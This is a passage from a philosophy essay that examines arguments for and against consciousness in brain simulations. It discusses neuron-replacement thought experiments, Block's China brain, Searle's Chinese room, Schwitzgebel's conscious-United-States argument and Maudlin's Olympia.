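Some philosophers reject gaps of this kind and hold that a vague word has an exact boundary, which nobody can know. On their view, experience ends when one particular neuron is replaced. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about Teru's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow. Eventually a slightly lighter touch leaves no sentence on the page. Experience might likewise represent the uniforms as bright red for as long as it represents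 anything.

This defence faces a difficulty if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. It seems that the patient would then be definitely blind, while still hearing the crowd and insisting that he can see. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the neurons involved in hearing produce experience only as part of the brain-wide pattern. Some theories of consciousness contradict this assumption.

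He also has to allow borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that there is always a definite answer to whether a given creature is conscious. Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single cells by very small steps, so it is hard to believe that consciousness has a sharp boundary along the way. Anyone who thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity has good reason to accept borderline cases, because "brain activity" is vague. The fading qualia argument is therefore weaker against such materialists than Chalmers supposes.

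### Could Joe be so wrong?

The philosopher John Searle denied that someone in Joe's position would have to be mistaken about his own experience. He imagined a patient who finds that he is going blind as chips gradually replace his brain. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." His beliefs about his experience are correct, but he no longer controls what he says.

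Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not form these beliefs. His amazement and his wish to cry out are new mental states, and something in the brain ought to correspond to them. But every remaining neuron is doing exactly what it would have done if he could see, and Searle presumably does not mean that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. If belief depended on the material as well as on the activity, the same activity would amount to enjoying a basketball game in a brain made of neurons and to panic in a brain made partly of chips, which seems arbitrary. Chalmers's argument is the stronger one, so if experience fades, the patient probably does not know it.

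Real patients with Anton syndrome are just as wrong about their experience, since they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe is sensible and healthy. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's ability to examine his own experience has failed completely, which looks very much like a malfunction. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organisation matches a healthy person's, but this assumes that organisation is what matters.

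Schwitzgebel develops a related objection in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). Chalmers wants to persuade people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious. If they are consistent, these people will not take Robot's word for it when it reports having vivid red experiences. It would be odd for them to doubt Robot's reports but trust those of the system just before it in the series, which has only one neuron left. It would also be odd to trust an ordinary person's reports but doubt those of an earlier system whose brain is still mostly neurons. Joe is somewhere in the middle of the series. One could extend to him either the trust we have in ordinary people or the doubt about Robot. Chalmers needs a reason to extend the trust, and Joe's normal functioning does not provide one, because Robot functions normally too.

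Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that one part of the brain handles introspection, and that it monitors the other parts through the signals they send it. Joe's introspective part is still made of neurons, but his visual areas are now silicon. The silicon sends the same signal neurons would have sent if they had been producing an experience of red, so Joe judges that he is seeing red, whether he is or not. The same explanation applies to the dancing colours, because the switch doesn't change any signal to the rest of the brain.

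Chalmers could answer that he relies on a general rule rather than on Joe's word. The rule is that rational, attentive, conscious beings judge their own experiences more or less correctly. But all the evidence for this rule comes from beings whose brains contain no silicon, and the dispute is about whether it also holds for Joe. Chalmers can still appeal to simplicity, since on his view a single rule covers everyone in the series. Schwitzgebel agrees that a single rule would be more elegant, but a person who suspects that only certain materials can support experience already suspects that nature is not that simple.

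### Would performing the experiment help?

Chalmers says there would be no point in trying to settle the question by replacing some of a patient's neurons and asking the patient whether anything had changed, because we already know what would happen. If he were the patient, he would report that the apple had stayed red throughout. He thinks this would make him even more convinced that organisation determines experience, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute.

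But the patient's report that their experience is unchanged would not be evidence either way. If the chips work as intended, the patient is a functional duplicate of their earlier self and is certain to give this report whether or not it is true. By Bayes's rule, hearing it therefore does not change the probability that their experience is unchanged. Someone who gave Chalmers's view a 30 per cent chance before the operation should still do so afterwards.

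Volunteering as the patient would not help either. If the chips produced a fainter or different experience, the patient would still judge that nothing had changed. Even if the surgeons later put the neurons back, the patient would remember watching the game in full colour, because the chips would have left the same traces in memory as the neurons would have.

The operation could, however, test whether the chips copy the neurons' function, though not whether they can support experience. If the patient began to slur words or complained that colours looked dull, he would not be a functional duplicate, and the principle of organisational invariance would not apply to him.

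Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital people* offers a further argument from a duplicate's testimony. Suppose a digital copy of Karnofsky learned exactly what it was and still concluded that it was conscious. It would have reached this conclusion by the same reasoning he uses about himself, with access to the same facts, so he would seem to have no grounds for thinking that he was right and the copy was wrong. This argument assumes that the two have the same evidence. But part of a person's reason for believing that they are in pain is the pain itself. If the copy feels nothing, it lacks that evidence, however closely its reasoning matches his.

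### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that the replacement could not happen as Chalmers describes it. In a talk quoted in *Digital people*, he says that philosophers pictured neurons as switches when they invented these thought experiments. Real neurons also take part in the spread of small molecules through the brain, and they respond to blood flow and to changes in the activity of their own genes. Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* therefore argues that a person whose neurons were replaced with chips would behave more and more differently as the replacement went on. Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) similarly argues that the job a part does limits what else could do that job, and that neuroscientists have found that the brain's parts do far more jobs than philosophers assumed in the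 1960s.

This does not refute organisational invariance, which applies only to functional duplicates. Chalmers adds that even if chips cannot gradually replace neurons, gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be strange if organisation determined experience only in those systems. But if only living cells can do what neurons do, the principle implies very little about machines.

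Godfrey-Smith allows that something non-biological might be conscious if it did all the same things, so he does not claim that the material matters apart from what it does. He disagrees with Chalmers largely about how much detail a replacement must reproduce, because he thinks the functions that matter include much of the cell's chemistry. If he is right, Kanai and Ma would require a simulation to reproduce the organisation of that chemistry too.

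*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues for consciousness in other materials without relying on replacement chips. The universe probably contains many intelligent species made of substantially different materials. Schwitzgebel, who defends an argument of this kind, thinks humans are unlikely to be among a lucky few made of the right material for consciousness. This is a reason to think that consciousness does not require human biochemistry. But that conclusion is weaker than Chalmers's principle, because an alien's consciousness might depend on some special property of its own material that a chip copy of a human brain would lack.

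A simulation avoids part of Godfrey-Smith's objection because a chip in a living brain has to release real molecules and respond to real blood, whereas a program only has to calculate their effects. He accepts that a full simulation of a brain's activities might be possible. *Digital people* raises a different problem. The argument about Joe requires a series of small steps from a brain to a simulation of one, and there seems to be no such series.

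*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* describes a series of replacements that gradually turns the whole brain into software. A tiny device takes the place of each neuron. It sends incoming signals to a computer, where a program simulates the neuron, and passes the results back to the living cells nearby. Once two connected neurons are both in the program, it also simulates the connection between them. Someone halfway through the series raises the same puzzle as Joe. Godfrey-Smith's objection still applies to the devices, because they have to behave like living cells wherever simulated neurons meet living ones. If they can, Chalmers's argument covers computer simulations as well as chips. He extends it in the same way to neurons replaced by people and finally by marks on paper.

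## People doing the brain's work by hand

Step 5 of the argument extends the conclusion from computers to crowds of people doing the same work by hand. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they count it as evidence against step 3 or step 4. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, and a Soviet science-fiction writer described one before then.

### From a stadium to a nation

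In Dneprov's short story *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians spend a Sunday in a stadium passing binary numbers to their neighbours. They follow rules without knowing what the game is for. The next day Professor Zarubin, who organised it, reveals that they were acting as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural, and that together they translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

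Zarubin concludes that machines do not think. One delegate objects that a single neuron has no thoughts either, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "superthoughts" that none of the players knew about. The delegate's objection is a good one, and philosophers later made it at length. The story differs from a brain simulation, though, because it is about thinking rather than experience and the crowd imitates a translation program.

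The philosopher Lawrence Davis applied the idea to pain in a 1974 talk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes from a report by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Davis imagined a giant robot whose parts were telephone lines and offices full of staff. If a functionalist theory of pain is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff carry out the functions the theory requires for pain, even if none of them feels any pain.

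The best-known version comes from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block argued against the view that a mental state is a state in a machine table, which lists what a system does and which state it enters next for every combination of state and input. He illustrated such a table with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Input | State 1 (nothing paid) | State 2 (five cents paid) |
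|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

Four people could do this machine's job, each responsible for one entry. Block supposes that a much longer table describes a human being, and that the government of China agrees to carry it out for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one entry. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. One citizen might wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 to an artificial body and change the letter to M. The body behaves just as the person would. If the table is all that matters for experience, the system also has the person's experiences.

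Writers often say that each citizen in Block's example stands for a neuron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the example this way and gives the citizens lists of telephone numbers to call. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter, also has each citizen stand for a neuron, in a version it calls slightly updated. In a classroom abridgement, Block's *The China Brain* (1978), an editor changed the original task to duplicating the function of neurons and put Block's own wording in a footnote.

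In Block's nation, one citizen acts at each step while the rest wait, and a single letter records the state of the whole system. The nation therefore lacks the brain's organisation at the level of neurons, billions of which work at once. Someone who thinks that experience depends on organisation at that level can agree with Block that his nation would feel nothing. In a note, Block concedes that the intuition against the crowd is weaker when a billion little men each simulate one neuron, the version that resembles a brain simulation run by hand.

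### How many people, and how long?

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few to fill a human being's machine table. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their calculation that it would take at least 10^30,000,000. Numbers this large arise easily because the table needs an entry for every combination of signals that could arrive. An eye has roughly a hundred million light receptors. If each sends a signal that is either on or off, the signals can occur in 2^100,000,000 combinations, a number with about 30 million digits. The Churchlands thought intuitions about such a large crowd were worth little because nobody can picture it.

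Sayan replies that the Churchlands wrongly assume every possible combination needs its own person, and argues that a mind could be simulated with far fewer people. A neuron-by-neuron simulation also avoids the problem, because its workers need rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, and nobody has to list every situation the whole brain could be in.

Such a simulation would still be extremely slow. By Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate, a model of the brain's spikes and synapse strengths requires about 10¹⁸ operations for each second of brain activity. If all eight billion people took part, never slept, and each completed one operation every ten seconds, each person would have 10¹⁸ ÷ (8 × 10⁹), or 125 million, operations to do. These would take 1.25 billion seconds, or about 40 years. At that rate, simulating an hour of brain activity would take more than 140,000 years. A single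 clerk would need about 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe, to simulate one second. If the model also had to include the voltages and ion channels within each neuron, one second would take all eight billion people about 400,000 years.

In his 1987 essay *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. If the crowd controlled a body, the workers would need decades to make it duck a thrown ball.

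Block takes the opposite view. He imagines that we meet a race of beings who seem almost inanimate until we watch time-lapse films of them. The films show them holding conversations, in which they say that they can make sense of us only by slowing down films of us. It would be strange to conclude that these beings have no minds. Block adds that his argument only requires the crowd to be possible in the broadest sense, so he could suppose that it works at normal speed.

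Dennett's point is about keeping up with events in the outside world, so it is no longer persuasive if the workers also calculate the simulated person's surroundings. A ball in the simulation then slows down as much as the hand that catches it. Nothing in the simulation reveals the delay, and the simulated person would estimate the same length for the headache as the original person would have.

Experience itself may still depend on how fast the underlying process runs. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that it requires a kind of rapid, synchronised exchange that happens between neurons but not between a brain and the outside world. Schwitzgebel (2014) replies in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* by imagining long-lived, planet-sized aliens whose internal signals take hours to arrive. If they behaved much as we do, only more slowly, he sees no principled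 reason to deny that they have experiences. Clark may be right about animals on Earth, but this would not show that every conscious being needs the same speed.

Churchland and Churchland's *Could a machine think?* (1990) describes a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. A sceptic who concluded that Maxwell was wrong would be mistaken, because the magnet is moving about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible waves. The example shows how badly intuition can mislead us about a process at an unfamiliar speed, which seems to help those who think the crowd would be conscious. But it gives no reason to think that speed is irrelevant to experience, since the magnet's speed determines whether the room lights up.

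### Block's argument from absurdity

A conscious nation seems absurd to Block, but he points out that intuitions are fallible and that people once found it just as obvious that the Earth stands still, so he doesn't rely on intuition alone. He argues that we should reject a doctrine that leads to an absurd conclusion when there is no independent reason to believe the conclusion, nobody can explain the absurdity away, and there is no good reason to believe the doctrine. He thought that simpler forms of functionalism met all three conditions, so functionalists had the burden of proof.

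Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive that 10¹¹ neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Block anticipated this reply and agreed that grey, quivering tissue doesn't intuitively seem a plausible place to find experience. But he argued that each of us knows that we have experiences and that we have a brain, which gives us an overwhelming reason to set aside doubts about brains but not about crowds.

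Block is right about this difference, but it supports his argument less than it seems to. We know from our own case that something about a brain is enough for experience, but not whether that is the brain's chemistry or its organisation, because in us the two always occur together. Our own case therefore removes a doubt about whether brains can be conscious, but gives no new reason to doubt that crowds can be. It also shows that a system can be conscious even though its parts and their activity don't seem conscious, so the fact that the crowd doesn't seem conscious is weaker evidence that it isn't.

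Block also considers what he should say if X-rays showed that his own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one entry of a machine table. He does not find this troubling. He has experiences, so supposing that he is a flea-head means supposing that a flea-head has experiences, which is what he doubts. He compares the question to asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God.

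His remaining argument is that the crowd's behaviour is much weaker evidence of pain than a person's. Nobody designed human beings to mimic anything, so when a person screams after an injury, the best explanation is that they are in pain. We can explain the artificial body's scream differently, because somebody designed the system to scream whenever the original person would have.

Like Schwitzgebel's similar argument about language models, this argument is less effective against a faithful brain simulation, even one run by hand. A body controlled by such a simulation screams partly because some of the workers are doing what the neurons involved in pain would have done. Design explains why the system has this organisation, and the organisation explains the scream. So the fact that somebody built the system on purpose is not evidence that it feels nothing. This does not prove that the system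 is in pain, because whether the organisation comes with pain is still in question.

Block's case also depends on the state of the debate in 1978. Philosophers have since given reasons to believe that organisation determines experience, including the arguments about neuron replacement, which have weaknesses but also some force. They have also tried to explain why a conscious crowd would seem absurd even if it were possible. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* attributes the intuition to the crowd's size, which prevents us from seeing it as a single thing. A highly intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects sending simple signals back and forth, and might wrongly insist that there could be no intelligence there. The chapter uses this example mainly to defend the claim that the crowd could have beliefs and intelligence, and treats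 feeling as a harder problem. But the same mistake about scale could affect judgements about feeling.

Block makes a similar distinction. He grants that if a crowd carried out every operation that a true psychological theory describes in a person, we would have good reason to think the crowd shared the person's beliefs. He still doubts that it would have qualia, because he sees no sign that psychology can explain them. He tentatively suggests that qualia depend on the brain's physical and chemical make-up. If they do, step 3 is false. However, his example of the nation adds no support for this hypothesis beyond the intuition he started with.

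### From neurons to a single clerk

To resolve the clash of intuitions, Chalmers repeats his neuron-replacement series with people instead of chips. He replaces each neuron with a tiny person who receives its signals, looks up the right response and sends it on, until the head contains only a network of people. If tiny people seem too far-fetched, normal-sized people can do the work outside the head, linked by radio to the places where the neurons used to be. The organisation stays the same throughout, so Chalmers's argument about fading qualia applies as it does to silicon chips.

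Chalmers reduces the number of workers in the second half of the series. One person takes over a neighbour's job as well as their own and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. Others double up too, until one clerk does all the work with a vast set of records. Chalmers concludes that if the marks on paper still have the brain's causal organisation, the system as a whole, not the clerk, has the original person's experiences. He calls the clerk only "a sort of causal facilitator", who makes one mark lead to the next.

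Chalmers's series is a problem for anyone who accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious but denies that a crowd doing the same work would be, because the same reasoning covers both. It cannot persuade someone who was not convinced by the argument about chips. Reducing the crowd to one clerk also changes how the parts interact, as well as what they are made of. A brain's neurons act at the same time and affect one another directly, whereas the clerk updates the records one after another, and one record can affect another only through the clerk. Whether marks on paper updated this way can have the brain's causal organisation is a question for step 4.

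### Searle's room

In 1980, Searle made the case of a single clerk famous by imagining himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he writes answers so good that they assume the room contains a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The original argument was about understanding, but Searle extended the conclusion to consciousness in a 2010 summary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

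The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the symbols and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle responded that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

But a single head might contain two minds. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" The answer need not be Searle's height, and the memories and opinions in the other answers are not his either. If someone understands the Chinese questions, it is evidently someone other than Searle. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* compares this to a Macintosh computer that imitates a Windows machine. The Macintosh system does all the calculations, but it has no information about which menus the imitated machine is displaying.

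In a 2002 article, Penrose expanded the room to the size of India and argued that it was very implausible that a person's rule-following could create an understanding of which that person was unaware. Zarubin made the same argument in his reply about superthoughts. The philosopher David Cole reverses the example by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would mistakenly find it incredible that their work produced a mind that understood English.

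The systems reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that the room doesn't understand it, but does not prove that the room does. Similarly, we should not expect a clerk to get a headache from calculating the brain activity of someone who has one, so the clerk's lack of pain is not evidence about whether the system as a whole has a headache.

Searle also considered a program that copied the nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. In this version, the man has water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons instead of boxes of symbols, and he opens valves as the program directs. Searle thought it obvious that there would still be no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this conclusion no longer follows from what the man does or doesn't know. It relies on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand, and Block thought intuitions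 of this kind needed support.

In 1990 Searle moved the example to a gymnasium full of people arranged as a parallel network, in answer to critics, including Churchland and Churchland, who thought that brain-like machines might succeed where ordinary programs had failed. The Churchlands reply that it is irrelevant that no individual in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in a brain understands English. They also calculate that a fair simulation, with one person per neuron and a child running messages across each synapse, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They say that such a system, if assembled, might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should assume by default that it would think.

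The Churchlands are less confident about Searle's original room. They doubt that it would think, because manipulating symbols one step at a time is very unlike what a brain does. This is a coherent way to distinguish a crowd from a single clerk, although Chalmers would ask at what point the thinking stopped as fewer people took on more of the jobs.

### Can a mind consist of other minds?

A functionalist could try to exclude crowds with a rule that no conscious being has conscious parts. Hilary Putnam, one of the first functionalists, adopted such a rule for pain in the 1960s, stipulating that an organism that can feel pain cannot consist of parts that could each feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees might feel pain as a single being, but as Schwitzgebel remarks, he did not explain why that would be impossible.

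The rule that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts is hard to state correctly. Block points out that it would imply that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites do not feel pain. He therefore considers a narrower version, which rules out consciousness in a system only if its conscious parts are crucial to its organisation.

Block's counterexample to this version is set in a region of space where matter is infinitely divisible and people much smaller than an electron live. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that they behave like those particles, producing convincing imitations of oxygen and carbon. A human colonist arrives, grows food and breathes the air, and after a few years the colonist's body consists mainly of these spaceships. The electrochemistry of the colonist's synapses is unchanged. Block thinks the colonist can clearly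 still think and feel pain, although the whole body now depends on the work of conscious pilots.

He also points to studies of people whose brain hemispheres were surgically separated and people with only one working hemisphere. These suggest that each hemisphere might have the organisation of a sentient being by itself. If so, Putnam's rule would imply that ordinary people with two hemispheres cannot feel pain.

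Block still sees a difference between the colonist and the nation of China. The pilots leave all the colonist's neurons and psychological processes working as before, while the nation has nothing like them. He suggests that the difference lies in how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. A crowd that simulates a brain neuron by neuron falls between these two cases, because it keeps the pattern of activity among the neurons but replaces what goes on inside each one. Whether this is enough for the whole to be conscious depends on the level of detail that matters for experience, and the workers' own consciousness does not help to settle that.

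Tononi's integrated information theory leads to another rule of this kind. When one system that integrates information is part of another, only the system that integrates the most is conscious. If individual workers integrate more information than the crowd does, the crowd has no experiences. Tononi defends the rule with Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things exist than we need to.

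Schwitzgebel argues that this rule has a stranger consequence than the one it avoids. If an election had so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate as a whole integrated more information than any voter's brain, every voter would lose consciousness, though they would go on talking and filling in forms as usual. A single postal ballot could push the electorate past that threshold. The example contains no contradiction, so someone with independent reasons to accept Tononi's theory could accept this result. But someone who adopts the rule only because group minds seem absurd still has to accept an absurd consequence.

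### Antheads and the United States

Schwitzgebel gives an example meant to make the idea of a mind made of smaller creatures seem natural. Visitors who look like woolly mammoths arrive from a planet near the star Antares. They think about ten times more slowly than humans, but they are excellent company. They learn our languages, enjoy Shakespeare, take jobs, marry and run for office. Then we discover that their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, and none of them knows who Shakespeare was. Complicated interactions among the insects produce the visitors' behaviour.

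Schwitzgebel calls the visitors antheads and thinks that materialists should accept that they are conscious, because it would be chauvinistic to deny it on the basis of what they have inside. Unlike Block's nation, the antheads evolved and nobody designed them to imitate human beings, so the argument from mimicry does not apply to them. If they are conscious, a conscious being can consist of many other creatures, even if each of those is conscious too.

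Schwitzgebel then argues that if rabbits and antheads are conscious, materialists should accept that the United States probably is too. Materialists generally think that brains produce experience because of how brains process information and respond flexibly to their surroundings. The United States does both. It has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light receptors in an eye. If even one three-hundredth of what stimulates those receptors counts as information from other people, there are about 10¹⁴ connections between people, roughly as many as between the neurons in a brain. The country also pursues goals and monitors itself. Its army moves around mountains, its census counts its members, and its government announces positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks that its responses are at least as intelligent as those of a small mammal.

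To the objection that the United States is not a single object because there are gaps between its members, Schwitzgebel responds by imagining a sea creature that can detach its limbs and send them off to hunt, while light signals keep its thinking fully integrated. The gaps in its body do not seem to matter. Chalmers suggested a better objection to him, without endorsing it. The country's complex abilities may come mostly from the abilities of individual people, and only slightly from how those people interact. Schwitzgebel replies that parts of a brain also do much of their work separately and then share the results, as when a rabbit's visual system detects a snake.

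The objection would be much less damaging to a hand-run simulation, because its workers need only follow simple rules, and whatever abilities the simulated person has come from how their work fits together. Unlike the simulation, the United States does not have the organisation of any human or animal brain, so a materialist can deny that it is conscious and still accept that a functional duplicate of a person would be. Schwitzgebel's argument assumes more broadly that a system with sufficiently rich information processing and behaviour is conscious even if it is organised quite differently from us. He presents the result partly as a challenge to materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes the United States without also excluding rabbits or intelligent aliens.

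The philosopher François Kammerer responded to the challenge in 2015 with a more refined rule against nested minds. Roughly, a group is not conscious if it has its mind-like organisation only because its conscious members think about the group as a whole. Soldiers and officials often act with the United States in mind, so the rule is meant to rule out a conscious United States. The pilots inside Block's colonist don't need to know anything about the colonist, so the colonist still counts as conscious.

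Schwitzgebel complains that other rules of this kind make a system's consciousness depend on small internal differences that don't affect anything it says or does, and that it could never detect in itself. The same complaint applies to Kammerer's rule. It would not exclude a hand-run simulation whose workers didn't know what their numbers represented, but it might exclude one whose workers passed the same numbers in the same order and followed their instructions only because they were thinking of the person they were simulating.

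## Whether a simulation has the brain's organisation or only describes it

According to step 4, a running simulation of a brain has the pattern of causes and effects that experience depends on. The best-known objection comes from Searle, who pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything, and others have since said the same about experience. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, note that a star's mass bends space and time around it, but a computer simulating a star bends them no more than it would when running a spreadsheet. They think that a simulated brain likewise has no experience.

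However, simulating some things produces the real thing. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5, the answer it reaches is the real sum. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) explains that anything with the right organisation can add, whereas a storm also needs wind and water. The storm example is therefore no evidence about consciousness until someone shows that consciousness, like a storm, needs more than the right organisation.

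The valve lifter in an engine, an example from Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), is a case in between. It can be made of many different materials but has to deliver enough energy to lift a valve. A computation has no such physical job. If experience were like lifting valves, a silicon brain might have it, while a program that only calculated what the brain would do might not.

The storm objection combines two doubts. The first is whether organisation is enough for experience, as step 3 claims. The second is whether a simulation has the brain's organisation or only describes it, as a book might.

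### One circuit, four versions

A very small example makes the second doubt easier to examine. A circuit has three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). At every step B takes the state that A had, C takes the state that B had, and A takes the state that C had. If a signal arrives from outside, A does the opposite of what C did. In symbols, with u for the signal and ⊕ for "exactly one of these is 1",

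A(t + 1) = C(t) ⊕ u(t), B(t + 1) = A(t), C(t + 1) = B(t).

If only A is on at the start, the circuit goes from 100 to 010 to 001 and back to 100. If a signal arrives at the first step, the circuit goes from 100 to 110 instead.

Suppose three neurons, wired in a ring, behave in this way. An ordinary computer can simulate them by keeping the three digits in three memory cells, while its processor fetches them, works out the new ones in turn, and writes them back. Three clerks can do the same job if each has a card marked 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Once a minute, each clerk radios the state of their card to the next clerk, and then each turns their card over if the rules require it. A single clerk can also do the job by pencilling the digits into three boxes in a notebook, then rubbing them out and writing in the new ones. A bell serves as the outside signal for the clerks.

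The three-neuron circuit is presumably too simple to feel pain, but it still bears on whether a simulation has a brain's organisation. If a computer or notebook simulating the circuit doesn't have the circuit's organisation, a larger one simulating a brain is unlikely to have the brain's organisation.

### Could a rock run the circuit?

To implement a computation, a physical system must go through states that follow one another as the computation requires. If that were the only requirement, implementing a computation would be far too easy, as Putnam argued in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*.

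The molecules of a rock lying in the sun are never in exactly the same arrangement twice. We can label the rock's state at nine o'clock 100, its state a minute later 010, the next 001, and the one after that 100 again. A state labelled 100 is then always followed by one labelled 010, just as in the circuit. With more labels, the same method would work for a longer computation. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every computation of a certain broad class. If he is right, a computer does have the brain's organisation, but so does the rock. Anyone who accepts step 3 would then have to say that the rock has the experiences of everybody who has ever lived.

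The usual answer is that the labels fit only what actually happened, whereas a real implementation would also have gone into the right states if its inputs had been different. If a signal had arrived at nine o'clock, the circuit would have gone to 110. Nothing about the rock ensures that it would have gone into a state called 110 if someone had rung a bell. The film of a chess computer's screen has the same limitation.

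Even this requirement is too weak for computations that take no input. In a 1996 article on Putnam's argument, Chalmers showed that an object containing a clock and a dial would meet it for any such computation, given suitable labels. He therefore also requires the separate components of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. One part of the rock would have to correspond to B, and changing that part alone would have to change the part corresponding to C a moment later. A rock would meet this condition only by an extraordinary coincidence.

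All four versions of the circuit do meet it. If someone secretly turns over the second clerk's card, the third clerk's card will be different a minute later. Changing a digit in the computer's memory or in the notebook has the same kind of effect. In these two versions one digit affects another only through the processor or the clerk, but Chalmers allows causes to work through intermediaries. This is a good answer to Putnam, and it gives step 4 some support, because it shows that a computer can have an organisation that rocks and books lack.

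### Maudlin's Olympia

According to the answer to Putnam, what a system computes depends on what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. Maudlin used this to argue against every computational theory of consciousness.

Maudlin supposes that some program produces a conscious experience when a machine runs it on a particular input. Anyone who knows the program and the input can work out in advance every step the machine will take. He then designs a second machine, named Olympia after the automaton in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann. Olympia is a row of water troughs, in which full and empty stand for 1 and 0. The builder arranges the troughs so that a moving arm goes through exactly the planned sequence of states by doing something very simple at each trough. Olympia would go wrong with any other input, so it is only replaying a computation.

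The builder can fix this by placing a copy of the original machine beside each trough, with a float that starts the copy if the water is not at the expected level. Olympia would now respond correctly to every input. But on the planned input the water is always at the expected level, so the copies never move.

The notebook can illustrate the same thing. Instead of the rules, the clerk has a list reading "100, 010, 001, 100" and copies out each line in turn. The rules are in a sealed envelope, which the clerk has orders to open if the bell rings. The bell never rings, but if it had, the clerk would have responded correctly, so the answer to Putnam suggests that the clerk is running the circuit. If the envelope held a blank sheet instead, the clerk would only be copying. Yet the clerk does exactly the same things in either case.

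Maudlin shows that three claims are inconsistent. The first is that any machine that runs the right program on the right input has the experience. The second is that nothing has an experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation. The third is that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, so an object that has no effect on that activity can't matter. The first claim implies that Olympia is conscious when the spare machines are in place, the second that she isn't when they are missing, and the third that the spare machines make no difference. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness is acceptable. He gives no weight to the intuition that water troughs are the wrong sort of thing to be conscious.

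Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for working something out with the computations a system actually performs, and that a computational theory remains possible once the two are separated. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that a computation consists of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A glass is fragile because of how it is built, whether or not anyone drops it, and a working circuit is likewise disposed to respond to signals because of how it is built. Spare machinery beside the circuit is not part of what gives it this disposition, so on Klein's view adding or removing that machinery does not change the computation.

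Kanai and Ma give a similar answer. They count a part of a system only if it is active in producing the system's present state. In the ring of neurons, C being off causes A to be off at the next step, so even a silent unit is active in this sense, but the envelope is not.

This deals with Olympia, but it isn't clear which other cases it excludes. Unit A could have a small separate component that reverses its state when a signal arrives and is otherwise idle. When no signal arrives, that component contributes no more than the envelope does. It would be surprising if two otherwise identical brains differed in experience only because one used a spare part to handle an unexpected noise.

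A materialist could instead reject Maudlin's third claim. Step 1 requires only that physical facts fix experience, and the capacities of idle parts are physical facts. A silent neuron that could have fired differs physically from one disabled by poison. It isn't contradictory to think that this difference could affect what someone feels while neither neuron fires, though it may seem odd. Olympia is therefore a serious problem for anyone who believes both that experience depends on computation and that it depends only on present activity. Someone who gives up the second belief can keep step 4.

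### Lerchner's mapmaker

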